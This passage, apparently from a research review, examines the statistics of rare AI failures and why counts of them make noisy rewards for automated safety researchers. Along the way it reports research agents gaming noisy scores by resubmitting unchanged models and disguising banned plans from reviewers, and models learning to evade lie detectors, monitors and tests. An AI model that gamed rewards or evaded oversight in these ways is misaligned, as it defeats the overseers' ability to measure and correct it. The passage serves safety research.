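| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Scheming here means pursuing hidden goals, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The 26.8% comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging safety research, where the figure was 43.7%. The figure was zero in eight of the 15 scheming tests.

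Being able to recognize a test is different from acting on it. GPT-5.2 identified a standard coding benchmark as a test every time it was asked, but its reasoning during the benchmark never mentioned an alignment test. On a scale of 0 to 100, however, monitors rated the influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at an average of 51 in the tests for scheming, 73 in the tests for reward hacking, and 0.08 in real use. These ratings are rough because they come from a language model reading another model's reasoning, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss.

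In other developers' tests, how often models mention being tested varies a lot. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports that the model did so in roughly 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model's safety tests with deployment prompts and finds that the model mentions being tested at similar rates in both, except on jailbreaks. In response to jailbreaks, the model sometimes says that the user is attempting one, which the developers think may help it resist.

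A model's statements about being tested may not match what it has noticed. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers have no reliable way to map a model's internal representation of its situation onto its statements and behavior. The share of ChatGPT replies in which the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation fell from 10.3 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have suspected a test less often or just mentioned its suspicions less often.

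#### When suspicion matters

Awareness distorts a forecast only when it differs between the test and deployment, as the formula shows. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) makes a related distinction between suspicion caused by the task itself, such as an unusually high-stakes request, and suspicion caused by the environment, such as a file system that looks fake. If the same tasks occur in deployment, the model will be equally suspicious there, and the test remains representative. Suspicion caused by the test environment disappears in deployment, so the test is no longer representative.

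This is the best argument for replaying real conversations. When $t$ is 5.12% and $d$ is 5.38%, $(t-d)$ is close to zero, so the example model's measured rate would be within 1% of its deployment rate.

However, the awareness experiment tested GPT-5.2 on replays of its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that they don't sound like its own. Similar averages also don't show that a model treats every conversation the same way. It could label 5% of the conversations in each set as tests and still react to a small difference between the sets that the monitors don't check for.

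#### A model that deceives only outside tests

In the extreme case, a deceptive model behaves well until it sees evidence of real deployment. More test rollouts help only if the model sometimes mistakes a test for deployment. If it does so in 1% of test rollouts, and then fails at the running example's rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 3 million rollouts, instead of 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To estimate the deployment failure rate from the result, the tester would also need to know how often the model was fooled, which can't be determined from the failures alone.

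If a model misbehaves only in response to a cue that no test contains, its measured failure rate is zero at any sample size. Replayed conversations come from the past, so they can't expose Hilton's model that misbehaves only once 2032 arrives, or one that misbehaves only with a tool that hasn't yet been released. Extreme value forecasts have the same weakness, since the ten highest elicitation probabilities would all come from queries without the cue.

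*The Evaluation Differential* recommends limiting safety claims to the conditions tested whenever a model's behavior may differ between testing and deployment. For a developer using replays, that would mean claiming a failure rate only for last month's conversations with last month's tools, then checking it against real traffic after release. Williams and colleagues note, however, that their judges often rely on the model's written reasoning to identify its intent, and a model that learned to hide its intent there could pass both the test and the monitoring.

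## Why is a rare-failure rate a noisy reward for automated safety research?

An automated safety researcher is an AI system that designs and runs experiments meant to reduce or measure harmful model behavior. In the simplest setup, it proposes a change to a model, such as new training data or a different training objective. Its reward is the measured drop in the model's failure rate after the change. When failures are rare, most of that measured drop can be due to chance.

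### Twenty changes that do nothing

Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 rollouts, and the researcher proposes twenty changes that have no effect at all. Each change gets a test of 2,000 rollouts, which will contain two failures on average. A single test has a 13.5% chance of containing none, so the chance that at least one of the twenty shows zero failures is

$$1-\left(1-0.999^{2000}\right)^{20} \approx 94.5\%.$$

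The top-scoring change of the twenty will almost always appear to have eliminated the failure. If one of the twenty actually halves the failure rate, it will rank first only about 13% of the time (with ties broken at random), compared with 5% for a random pick.

An error in the "before" measurement affects the results for all twenty changes. If the original model also gets only 2,000 rollouts, it has a 14% chance of failing four or more times. The twenty useless changes would then appear, on average, to cut the failure rate by at least half.

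By the formula for comparing two rates, reliably detecting a halving of the failure rate takes about 47,000 rollouts per change, or 940,000 for all twenty. With that many rollouts, a change that really halves the rate would rank first about 97% of the time. But if all twenty changes are useless, separate tests at the usual 5% level would show at least one improvement about 40% of the time. Dividing the 5% error allowance among the twenty changes corrects for this but raises the total to about 1.8 million rollouts.

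Average loss is a much steadier reward for the same number of tokens. At 500 tokens per rollout, each small test uses a million tokens. With the illustrative figures used earlier for loss, the difference in loss between two versions of a model on the same million tokens of text has a standard error of about 0.0009. The luckiest of twenty useless changes would appear to lower the loss by about 0.0017, or 0.07%, whereas in the failure test it appears to remove 100% of the failures. A change that really lowered the loss by 0.4% would therefore stand out clearly.

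### What the noise does to learning

A developer could use these rewards to train the researcher itself by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Let $\pi(a)$ be the probability that the researcher proposes change $a$, and $R(a)$ the true reduction in the failure rate. Policy-gradient methods, the standard approach for language models, adjust the researcher's parameters on average in the direction

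$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\right].$$

If the test adds an error that averages zero for every proposal, the expected direction of the updates stays the same. The individual updates become noisier, so learning takes more attempts. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and half of the proposals halve it while the rest do nothing. With 2,000 rollouts per proposal, test error adds six times as much variance to the reward as real differences between proposals do, so the researcher needs roughly seven times as many attempts as it would with perfect measurements.

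These errors may be acceptable because they average out over many proposals. If proposing a change and training the model takes as much compute as 10,000 rollouts, the most efficient test in this example uses about 11,000 rollouts per change, far fewer than the 47,000 needed to judge one change on its own. A developer who has to pick one of twenty changes can't rely on this averaging.

Zero-mean noise can also easily bias the reward. Suppose the reward is the percentage reduction in failures, with a floor of zero for changes that appear to make things worse. A useless change then gets a positive reward when its test is lucky and zero when it is unlucky, so its average reward is 27% when tested on 2,000 rollouts. A change that halves the true failure rate averages 55%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 50 points to 28.

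#### Comparing attempts within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, scores several attempts at the same task against each other. Each attempt's advantage determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. When every attempt gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that tasks where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails therefore contribute nothing to learning.

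Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 rollouts. If the researcher proposes eight useless changes and tests each with 100 rollouts, there is a 45% chance that none of the tests contains a failure, which leaves no signal for comparing the changes. The problem is worse for a developer who trains the target model directly on its own rollouts. If the rollouts are grouped in eights, 99.2% of groups would contain no failure, so the developer would need about 125 groups to find one that provides any signal.

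Dividing by $\sigma$ creates a different problem when the rewards differ only by chance. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that if a group has $n^+$ successes and $n^-$ failures, each success gets a weight of $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, so a lone success gets a disproportionately large weight, as does a lone failure. If eight changes are tested and only one test happens to contain a failure, that change gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each, however small the difference in measured rates. Training would discourage that change as strongly as if it were the only bad one in the group.

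Two variants of GRPO handle $\sigma$ differently, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so tiny differences in reward produce tiny updates. DAPO discards groups in which $\sigma$ is zero and samples new ones. Neither variant distinguishes real differences in reward from those due to chance, and DAPO's resampling also slows training. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a study of models that assess image quality, 15.75% of GRPO groups had no variation in reward. DAPO removed them but needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time. With 99.2% of groups uninformative, it would need far more of both.

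#### Keeping the best result

The automated safety researchers tested so far mostly work by search. The researcher model stays fixed, proposes changes one after another, and builds on the ones that score well. Errors in the scores don't average out in such a search because keeping the highest score also selects for luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect on two text-classification tasks by comparing loops that scored each candidate on 16 items with loops that used 256. In two batches of four runs per setting, the larger scoring set reduced the overstatement of accuracy by 7.5 to 16.2 percentage points. Accuracy on held-out data was only 1.8 to 6.5 points higher, and none of those differences was statistically significant. The small scoring set clearly made the reported results too optimistic, but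 there is only weak evidence that it led to worse final systems.

A search can also lose real gains by continuing to accept changes that scored well by luck. In one run reported in *Regimes* (2026), a system that tries to improve an AI's performance on a memory benchmark accepted five changes in a row. It was 9 points ahead after the third, but the last two were accepted by chance, and it finished only 1 point ahead. *Regimes* attributes this partly to a high starting accuracy of 88%, which left little room for real improvement. A model that already behaves well in 99.9% of rollouts leaves much less room.

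### Ways to reject lucky results

The simplest remedy is to retest the apparent winner on fresh rollouts that weren't used to select it. In the running example, screening all twenty changes takes 40,000 rollouts, and properly comparing the winner with the original model takes another 94,000. The retest catches most changes that won by luck, but it doesn't recover a good change that was eliminated in screening. A change that really halves the failure rate would win the screening and pass the retest only about 11% of the time. Retesting every change that showed zero failures, about three on average, raises this to 29% but brings the total to about 230,000 rollouts.

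Some research systems accept changes using rules that work well for ordinary scores but poorly for rare failures. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a change at once if the gain is more than twice the standard deviation between repeated runs. A smaller gain needs a second run, and both runs must beat the current best. In the running example, the standard deviation is about 1.4 failures, so a change would have to remove more than 2.8 failures to pass at once, but the original model averages only two. Every promising change would therefore go to a second run. Even if the original failure rate is known exactly, a useless change has a 16% chance of beating it twice, so there is a 97% chance that at least one of the twenty would pass.

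*Recursive Code Evolution for Task-Oriented Semantic Communications* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It averages results over three training seeds, resamples the validation images 2,000 times, and accepts a change only if the gain exceeds 0.005 and at least 95% of the resamples show an improvement. For a failure rate of 0.001, this rule would reject every change because the rate can't fall by 0.005. Without the minimum gain, a change would still have to eliminate at least three observed failures and introduce none.

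Stricter rules also reject more real improvements. *ScienceClaw* (2026), a benchmark for scientific AI agents, analyzes a rule that accepts a change if it improves more test cases than it worsens. Suppose there are two test cases, and a useless change improves each with probability $p$ and worsens each with probability $p$. The rule accepts this change with probability $2p-3p^2$. Requiring both cases to improve lowers the probability to $p^2$, which for $p = 0.2$ is a drop from 28% to 4%. But a good change that improves each case half the time, and never worsens one, would then pass only 25% of the time instead of 75%.

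#### Stopping a test early

Another way to save rollouts is to stop each test as soon as the result is clear, but an ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way. Checking a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the false-positive rate to about 19%.

A sequential test remains valid however often the tester checks the results. One version, based on Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, keeps a running likelihood ratio, which compares how well two failure rates fit the results so far. If a tester wants to know whether a change has halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio starts at 1. Each clean rollout multiplies it by about 1.0005, and each failure multiplies it by 0.5. If the change doesn't affect the failure rate, the chance that the ratio ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$.

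With twenty changes, the tester could accept a change when its ratio reaches 400 and drop it when the ratio falls below 0.2. If all twenty are useless, the chance of accepting any of them is then at most 5%. A change that eliminates the failure passes after about 12,000 rollouts. For other changes, each observed failure adds about 1,400 to the number needed to pass. On average, the test takes about 9,500 rollouts to reject a useless change and about 31,000 to decide on one that halves the failure rate, which passes 84% of the time. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 49,000 rollouts for every change. For twenty useless changes, the sequential test uses about 190,000 rollouts in total, compared with nearly a million for the fixed-length test.

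These figures assume that the tester already knows the original model's failure rate. Measuring it with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 rollouts, but the tester only has to do this once. If that measurement is too high, the tester will judge every later change too leniently.

A tester can also drop weak candidates in rounds, for example by running 2,000 rollouts on each, removing the worse half, and testing the rest for longer. If one of the twenty changes halves the failure rate, it has about an 80% chance of passing the first round. Early rounds are much better at finding harmful changes. A change that raised the failure rate tenfold would produce about 20 failures in 2,000 rollouts, and the tester could reject it immediately.

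### How studies have scored automated safety researchers

In the largest published study so far, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) deliberately avoided rare failures. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to fix, one at a time. They later retitled the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which describes its scope more accurately.

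Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and saw each other's results on a shared leaderboard. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The reward came from three to five benchmarks per failure. If a benchmark's score is $b$ before training and $s$ after it, with 1 as a perfect score, the share of the safety gap closed is

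$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

The final score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that fails to improve any one benchmark scores zero.

Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only if the original model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. If the score is the share of safe answers, the model failed between 10% and 95% of the time. On one hallucination benchmark, it scored 0.577, so about 42% of its answers failed. They also required at least 25 independently graded samples per benchmark, and the average was around 200.

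| Failure | Methods tried | Safety gap closed by the best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

These figures overstate the gains somewhat, as Chen and colleagues say, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The overstatement is probably modest. If 150 methods all truly closed half the gap on four benchmarks, each with 200 samples and a baseline failure rate of 50%, the best would typically appear to close about 58%. Luck on that scale can't explain the 82% for deception, although it could be a substantial part of the 26% for sycophancy. Anthropic also reports an average of 85% for deception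 across several runs, which suggests that the result is repeatable, though every run has the same upward bias.

The same scoring system would break down for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 rollouts. A benchmark with 200 samples would show no failures 82% of the time. The baseline score would then be 1, and the formula would divide by zero.

#### Tests on data the agents never saw

For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used these benchmark scores to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, which generates conversations to provoke misbehavior. The chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure and conversation length. This is the best evidence that the improvements are real, because Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to choose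 the methods.

The Petri results are less encouraging for the top-ranked methods. Chen and colleagues ran 100 audits on each of four deception methods from different parts of the ranking, scored from 1 (safest) to 10. The original model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. In both cases, nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. The benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, and some of the winners' lead may have been luck.

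When agents worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap there but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it made the model worse on another. The method exploited something specific to the first benchmark, so more samples from that benchmark would have measured the misleading gain more precisely without correcting it.

Noise can also hide side effects. The study rejected a method if it significantly reduced the model's scores on any of three capability tests. On the 200-question instruction-following test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count as significant. All ten winning methods passed, although they all lowered this score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

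#### Resubmitting and hoping

Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 research attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked, reached the top three on a leaderboard. Resubmitting gains little with 200 samples and common failures, but in the running example, an agent that submitted the same useless change twenty times would have a 94.5% chance of getting a perfect score at least once.

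An earlier experiment suggests that limiting the number of submissions does little to prevent cheating. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The score was the share of the performance gap between the two models that training recovered. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% and human researchers 23%. Anthropic allowed unlimited submissions, which made cheating worse. It found that a cap suppressed the cheating only when it was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

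#### Failure rates as explicit targets

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) explicitly targets a failure rate below 5%, with a drop of no more than 1% on capability benchmarks. Its agent writes test queries, fine-tunes the model, and adjusts the training settings over 30 rounds.

The agent wrote 20 harmful queries for each of roughly 50 to 60 types of attack and held out about 10% of the types for a final test. The final test therefore had around 110 harmful queries, if the split was exact. The best reported sycophancy result on the held-out types was a failure rate of 5.3%, or about six failures. The 95% interval would run from about 2% to 12%, which is too wide to tell whether the model met the 5% target.

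On an outside sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 68% to 42%, a change much larger than the reported margins of about 2.5 points either way. The capability scores had similar margins, which are too wide to confirm that any drop in capability was under 1%.

None of these studies rewarded an agent for reducing a failure as rare as 1 in 1,000. Chen and colleagues list rare failures as an open problem and suggest developing estimates of low probabilities that are accurate enough for agents to optimize against.

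### Do capabilities experiments have the same problem?

Capabilities researchers, who try to make models more useful or more efficient, often have a steadier reward than a rare-failure rate. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent edits a training program, trains a small model for 300 seconds, and keeps the edit if the loss on a validation text falls. The test measures each model's loss precisely, but rerunning the same program produces a slightly different model each time.

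This training noise can be large compared with the gains. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) ran a similar loop and found a standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte between training runs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two of the changes it tested had effects about three and nine times that size, so a few runs were enough to detect them, but smaller gains are harder to detect. It also cites an estimate from another training benchmark that checking each change with one training run would accept about one in seven useless changes. At that rate, a loop that tests twenty useless changes has about a 95% chance of accepting at least one, nearly the same as in the rare-failure example.

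Agents often build on these false gains. On a benchmark that rewards faster training, *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on an improvement that wasn't real. Repeating a run changed the loss more than most of the agents' edits did. Training an agent to operate a computer can be even noisier. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) retracts its earlier finding that one training update never worked, which was based on 0 successes in 14 attempts. Across five seeds, the success rate after the same update ranged from 0% to 86%.

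Many alignment failures are common enough to measure with few rollouts. Detecting a drop in the failure rate from 50% to 25% takes about 55 rollouts per model, nearly a thousand times fewer than detecting a drop from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. For sycophancy in a small model, training noise is probably a bigger concern than having too few test rollouts, as it is for many capabilities experiments.

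Rare events give a noisy reward in any field, and some capabilities are as rare as the rarest failures. For example, a model might solve a very hard mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts, so nearly every group of attempts would score zero and provide no learning signal.

An automated researcher gets a noisier reward as it makes a rare failure rarer, but a clearer one as it makes a rare skill more common. Detecting that a success rate has doubled from 1 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 rollouts per model. Detecting that a failure rate has halved from 1 in 1,000 takes twice as many, because the improved model produces fewer of the events being counted. The next doubling takes about 12,000 rollouts to detect, while the next halving takes 94,000.

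## Can estimates and forecasts of rare failures be used as rewards?

Counting rare failures gives an automated safety researcher a noisy reward, because a test of reasonable size contains few of them. A developer could instead reward the researcher for lowering an estimated failure rate, for forecasting the rate accurately, or for improving a proxy that is easier to measure. There seems to be no published test of such a reward on a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000, so the evidence comes from related experiments. The worked examples are hypothetical calculations.

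### Rewarding a lower estimate

Wu and Hilton argue that training a model to minimize an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it not to fail on them. The gradient of the estimate shows why. Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the inputs from the search, $w(x_i)$ their importance weights, and $f_\theta(x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ fails on input $x$. With the weights held fixed,

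$$\nabla_\theta\, \hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,f_\theta(x_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(x_i).$$

An input on which the model almost never fails has a tiny $f_\theta(x_i)$ and usually contributes almost nothing to the training signal, so nearly all of the signal comes from failing inputs that the search has already found. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, this method gives likely inputs more weight than unlikely ones, but it still has nothing to train on if the search finds no failing input.

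Wu and Hilton suggest that activation extrapolation could offer a new way to reduce rare failures, because it can give a nonzero estimate even when no sampled input causes a failure. With QLD, for example, the training signal could come from recombined activations that no sampled input produced.

The Alignment Research Center describes a version of adversarial training that uses distributions of inputs instead of single inputs. The developer represents the inputs as a Gaussian, chooses the mean and covariance that maximize the estimated probability of catastrophe, and trains the model to minimize that probability. Eric Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, names two obstacles to training against a catastrophe detector. A model smarter than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector accepts, and estimating the detector's average output by sampling is far too slow when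 catastrophes are rare.

So far, the center has trained only very small networks on an estimate computed without samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a network 8 neurons wide learned to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with similar compute per step. The loss measured the average disagreement between the two networks, not a rare failure.

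The same paper tested rare events separately, on untrained networks 256 neurons wide. Using about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary samples, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. But its guarantees cover random networks, and training makes a network less random. The researchers suspect this is why their training experiment was less efficient. They expect that making estimates for an adversarially chosen network would require information about how it was chosen.

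#### How the estimate can fall without the failure rate

Suppose a model gives a direct harmful answer in 9 of every 100,000 rollouts and a harmful answer written as a story in 1. The proposal model produces only direct answers, so the estimate is 9 in 100,000, close to the true rate of 10. The researcher then tries two changes.

| Change | True rate per 100,000 | Estimated rate per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
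| None | 10 | 9 |
| Halve both kinds of failure | 5 | 4.5 |
| Turn every direct answer into a story | 10 | 0 |

The change that does nothing for safety gets the better estimate. Retesting on fresh rollouts would reveal a result that was due to luck, but fresh samples from the same proposal would give zero again. Something similar could happen with Angell and colleagues' steering method if a new training method made the model refuse through a mechanism that the steering leaves intact. The steered model would then refuse too, and the test would show no failures no matter how often the original model failed.

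A change can also break the trend that an extrapolation relies on. In the earlier example of Logit Path Extrapolation, the blended model complied 10% of the time at $\alpha = 0.7$ and 1% at $\alpha = 0.8$, which gave an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. If a change lowers the rate at 0.8 to 0.5% and affects nothing else, the estimate falls to 1 in 80,000, although the original model is no safer.

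The extreme value forecast of Jones and colleagues can fall when the model gets worse. In the earlier example, the highest and tenth-highest elicitation probabilities in the test were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, which gave a forecast of 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 queries. If the tenth highest rises to 1 in 100,000 and the highest stays the same, the scores rise more slowly toward the top, and the forecast drops to about 0.3%. The real method fits ten points instead of two, but raising the lower ones can still reduce the forecast.

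Activation methods have the same weakness. In the earlier QLD example, the failure needs two independent parts and has a true rate of 1 in 100 million. If a change makes each part half as common but makes the second occur 1% of the time when the first does, QLD's estimate falls fourfold on average, to 1 in 400 million, while the true rate rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 2 million. At that rate, a sample of 65,536 inputs would have only about a 3% chance of containing a failure.

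The Alignment Research Center gives a more extreme example for methods that model one layer at a time. One layer computes a scrambled bit from the input, and the next computes the same bit again and checks that the two match. They always match, but such a method models the two bits as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. If a failure required twenty such matches, the same reasoning would put its probability at about 1 in a million, even though it would happen every time.

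The center also argues that an estimate doesn't need to be very accurate to identify a deceptive model, because such a model would behave catastrophically far more often than an honest one. This is a reasonable argument for using a rough estimate to check a finished model, but a weaker one for using it as a reward, because a researcher can try many variants. If the estimator has an independent 1% chance of missing the dangerous mechanism in each deceptive model, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 deceptive models would pass.

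#### Evidence from training against detectors

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) shows that training can teach models to exploit a detector's mistakes. The researchers used a lie detector to help label responses, then trained models on those labels. When they used GRPO and the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, the trained model answered the overwhelming majority of queries deceptively. The trained models nearly always evaded the detector they were trained with.

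On a fixed model, a judge that misses 30% of failures understates the failure rate by 30%, which is easy to correct. Once the model is trained against the judge, most of the remaining failures may be ones the judge misses, so the old correction no longer works.

Deception rose much less with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. One likely reason is that DPO usually trains on a fixed set of responses, while GRPO keeps generating new ones and can find lies that the detector misses.

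*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reviews similar findings from other researchers. Models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations, and penalizing a model for writing down plans to exploit its reward can teach it to obscure its reasoning. Using deception probes directly in reinforcement learning causes a similar problem, but a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model prevents it, as does a suitable weight on the probe's penalty, so optimizing against a safety measurement doesn't always make it unreliable.

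In those experiments, training acted directly on the model being measured. An automated researcher influences the model less directly, by choosing data and training methods. In ten research attempts studied by Chen and colleagues, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get past the monitor. In eight, they disguised a banned plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts reached the top three on a leaderboard. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a more reward-seeking researcher could manipulate the evaluations themselves.

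### Rewarding accurate forecasts

A developer could instead reward the researcher for predicting the failure rate correctly, whether it is high or low. The researcher would then gain nothing by making a useless change look good.

If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the Itakura–Saito loss is about 6.7 for a claim of 1 in 100,000 and 1.4 for a claim of 1 in 1,000. But computing these losses requires the true rate, which a developer who needs a forecast doesn't know.

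The developer can use the observed outcomes instead. For a claimed rate $p$ and a test with $k$ failures in $n$ rollouts, dropping the terms that don't depend on $p$ leaves

$$L(p) = \frac{k/n}{p}+\ln p.$$

If the true rate is $q$, the average of $k/n$ is $q$, so the expected loss is $q/p+\ln p$. Its derivative is $(p-q)/p^2$, which is zero only at $p=q$. Claiming the true rate therefore gives the lowest expected loss for a test of any size, even a single rollout.

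In any one test, however, a wrong claim can easily score better than a correct one. The table shows how often this happens when the true rate is 1 in 10,000.

| Rollouts | Expected failures | Claiming half the true rate beats the honest claim | Claiming twice the true rate beats the honest claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 13% | 14% |
| 1 million | 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

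Scoring one forecast precisely takes about as many rollouts as measuring the rate, even with the more common logarithmic score. Under that score, with 100,000 rollouts, a forecast of half the true rate would outscore a forecast of the true rate 22% of the time, and a forecast of twice the true rate would do so 8% of the time.

Extreme claims make the reward even noisier. A researcher that claims a rate of 1 in a billion scores 11.5 points more than it would with an honest claim whenever a test of 10,000 rollouts contains no failures, which happens 37% of the time. Otherwise it scores lower by about 100,000 points or more. Because of these losses, honest claims score better on average, but a training run with few forecasts might include only cases where the extreme claim scores higher.

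A developer can divide a fixed number of rollouts among many forecasts. If a researcher always claims half the true rate, testing 100 forecasts with 10,000 rollouts each reveals the bias as reliably as testing one forecast with a million. This helps with training a forecaster, but it doesn't show whether any particular forecast is right.

The choice of loss also affects how the researcher would make its estimates. Judging by the rankings in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a reward based on the Itakura–Saito loss would favor methods that tend to overestimate.

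#### Predicting and improving are different jobs

A reward for accuracy doesn't encourage the researcher to make models safer. If it chooses its own experiments, it can propose changes that do nothing and correctly predict that nothing will happen. If it controls both the training and the forecast, it could make the failure rate match the forecast, even when that leaves the model more dangerous. It would be safer to have one system propose changes and another predict the results, with separate rewards.

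Chen and colleagues suggest forecasters that would mostly guide research. One would predict whether a proposed fix will work, so that researchers can save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas. Another would use information about one generation of models to predict new or rare failures in the next. The second forecaster would have little data to learn from. OpenAI's replay study tracked 20 behaviors across four models, which gives at most 60 changes from one model to the next.

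Deployment could supply the outcomes with less extra compute, because users generate the rollouts anyway. In the running example, the 100 failures a day would be enough to score a forecast after one day if people check the judge's flags. This is reasonable for minor failures, but not for those where even the first instance does serious harm.

### Rewarding a cheaper proxy

A useful proxy gives a clear signal from a small test and falls whenever the rare failure becomes rarer. The log-probability of a specific harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues used in most of their misuse forecasts, meets the first requirement very well because it can be computed without sampling.

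Let $y^*$ be one particular harmful answer and $p$ the elicitation probability of the query. Then

$$\log P(y^*) = \log p + \log \Pr(y^* \mid \text{failure}).$$

The proxy tracks the elicitation probability exactly when $y^*$ keeps the same share of all failures. This is plausible for a change that makes the model less willing to answer in any wording, but not for one that targets $y^*$ itself. Suppose a harmful answer has 1,000 equally likely wordings, including $y^*$, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. Making $y^*$ 1,000 times rarer greatly improves the proxy but lowers the elicitation probability by only 0.1%.

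Jones and colleagues also use the probability of a key word, given the beginning of the harmful answer. These probabilities are higher and more convenient, but they apply to a setting where an attacker can write the start of the model's reply. A change that stops the model from ever beginning such a reply could eliminate the failure in ordinary use without affecting these probabilities.

Yang and colleagues describe a proxy that is perfect in principle, which scores a partial output by the probability that the failure will eventually occur. Before the first token, this score is the failure rate, so computing it exactly means solving the original problem. Even GPT-2 Small has about $10^{47}$ possible 10-token outputs. A separate model could learn to approximate the score, but at the running example's failure rate, ordinary rollouts would provide only one failure per 10,000 examples.

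#### Using milder failures

A researcher could also work on a milder failure that is more common. Suppose a model misleads the user in 1 in 100 rollouts, and 1% of those cases turn into serious deception. Serious deception then occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts. Detecting a halving of the rate takes about 4,700 rollouts per model for the mild failure and 470,000 for the serious one.

The saving from measuring the mild failure instead of serious deception is real if both have the same cause and the change to the model weakens that cause. But if the change eliminates only careless errors, the rate of the mild failure could fall by 60% while serious deception stays at 1 in 10,000. The change might also teach the model to replace obvious lies with subtler ones, and then the measured rate would fall as the model became more dangerous.

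To check whether the proxy still works, the developer has to measure how often mild failures turn into serious ones. Measuring that 1% share with a relative error of 10% takes about 10,000 mild failures, which requires a million ordinary rollouts. If the mild failure always comes earlier in the same rollout, splitting can reduce the number of rollouts needed. The developer could collect about 100 mild failures from 10,000 rollouts, then continue each one 100 times. That would produce about 100 serious failures from 20,000 full or partial rollouts, with a relative error of at least 14%. Splitting can't be used this way when the mild and serious failures happen in separate conversations.

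Chen and colleagues used provoked failures as a reward in an experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 built training data to improve the model's scores on Petri. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

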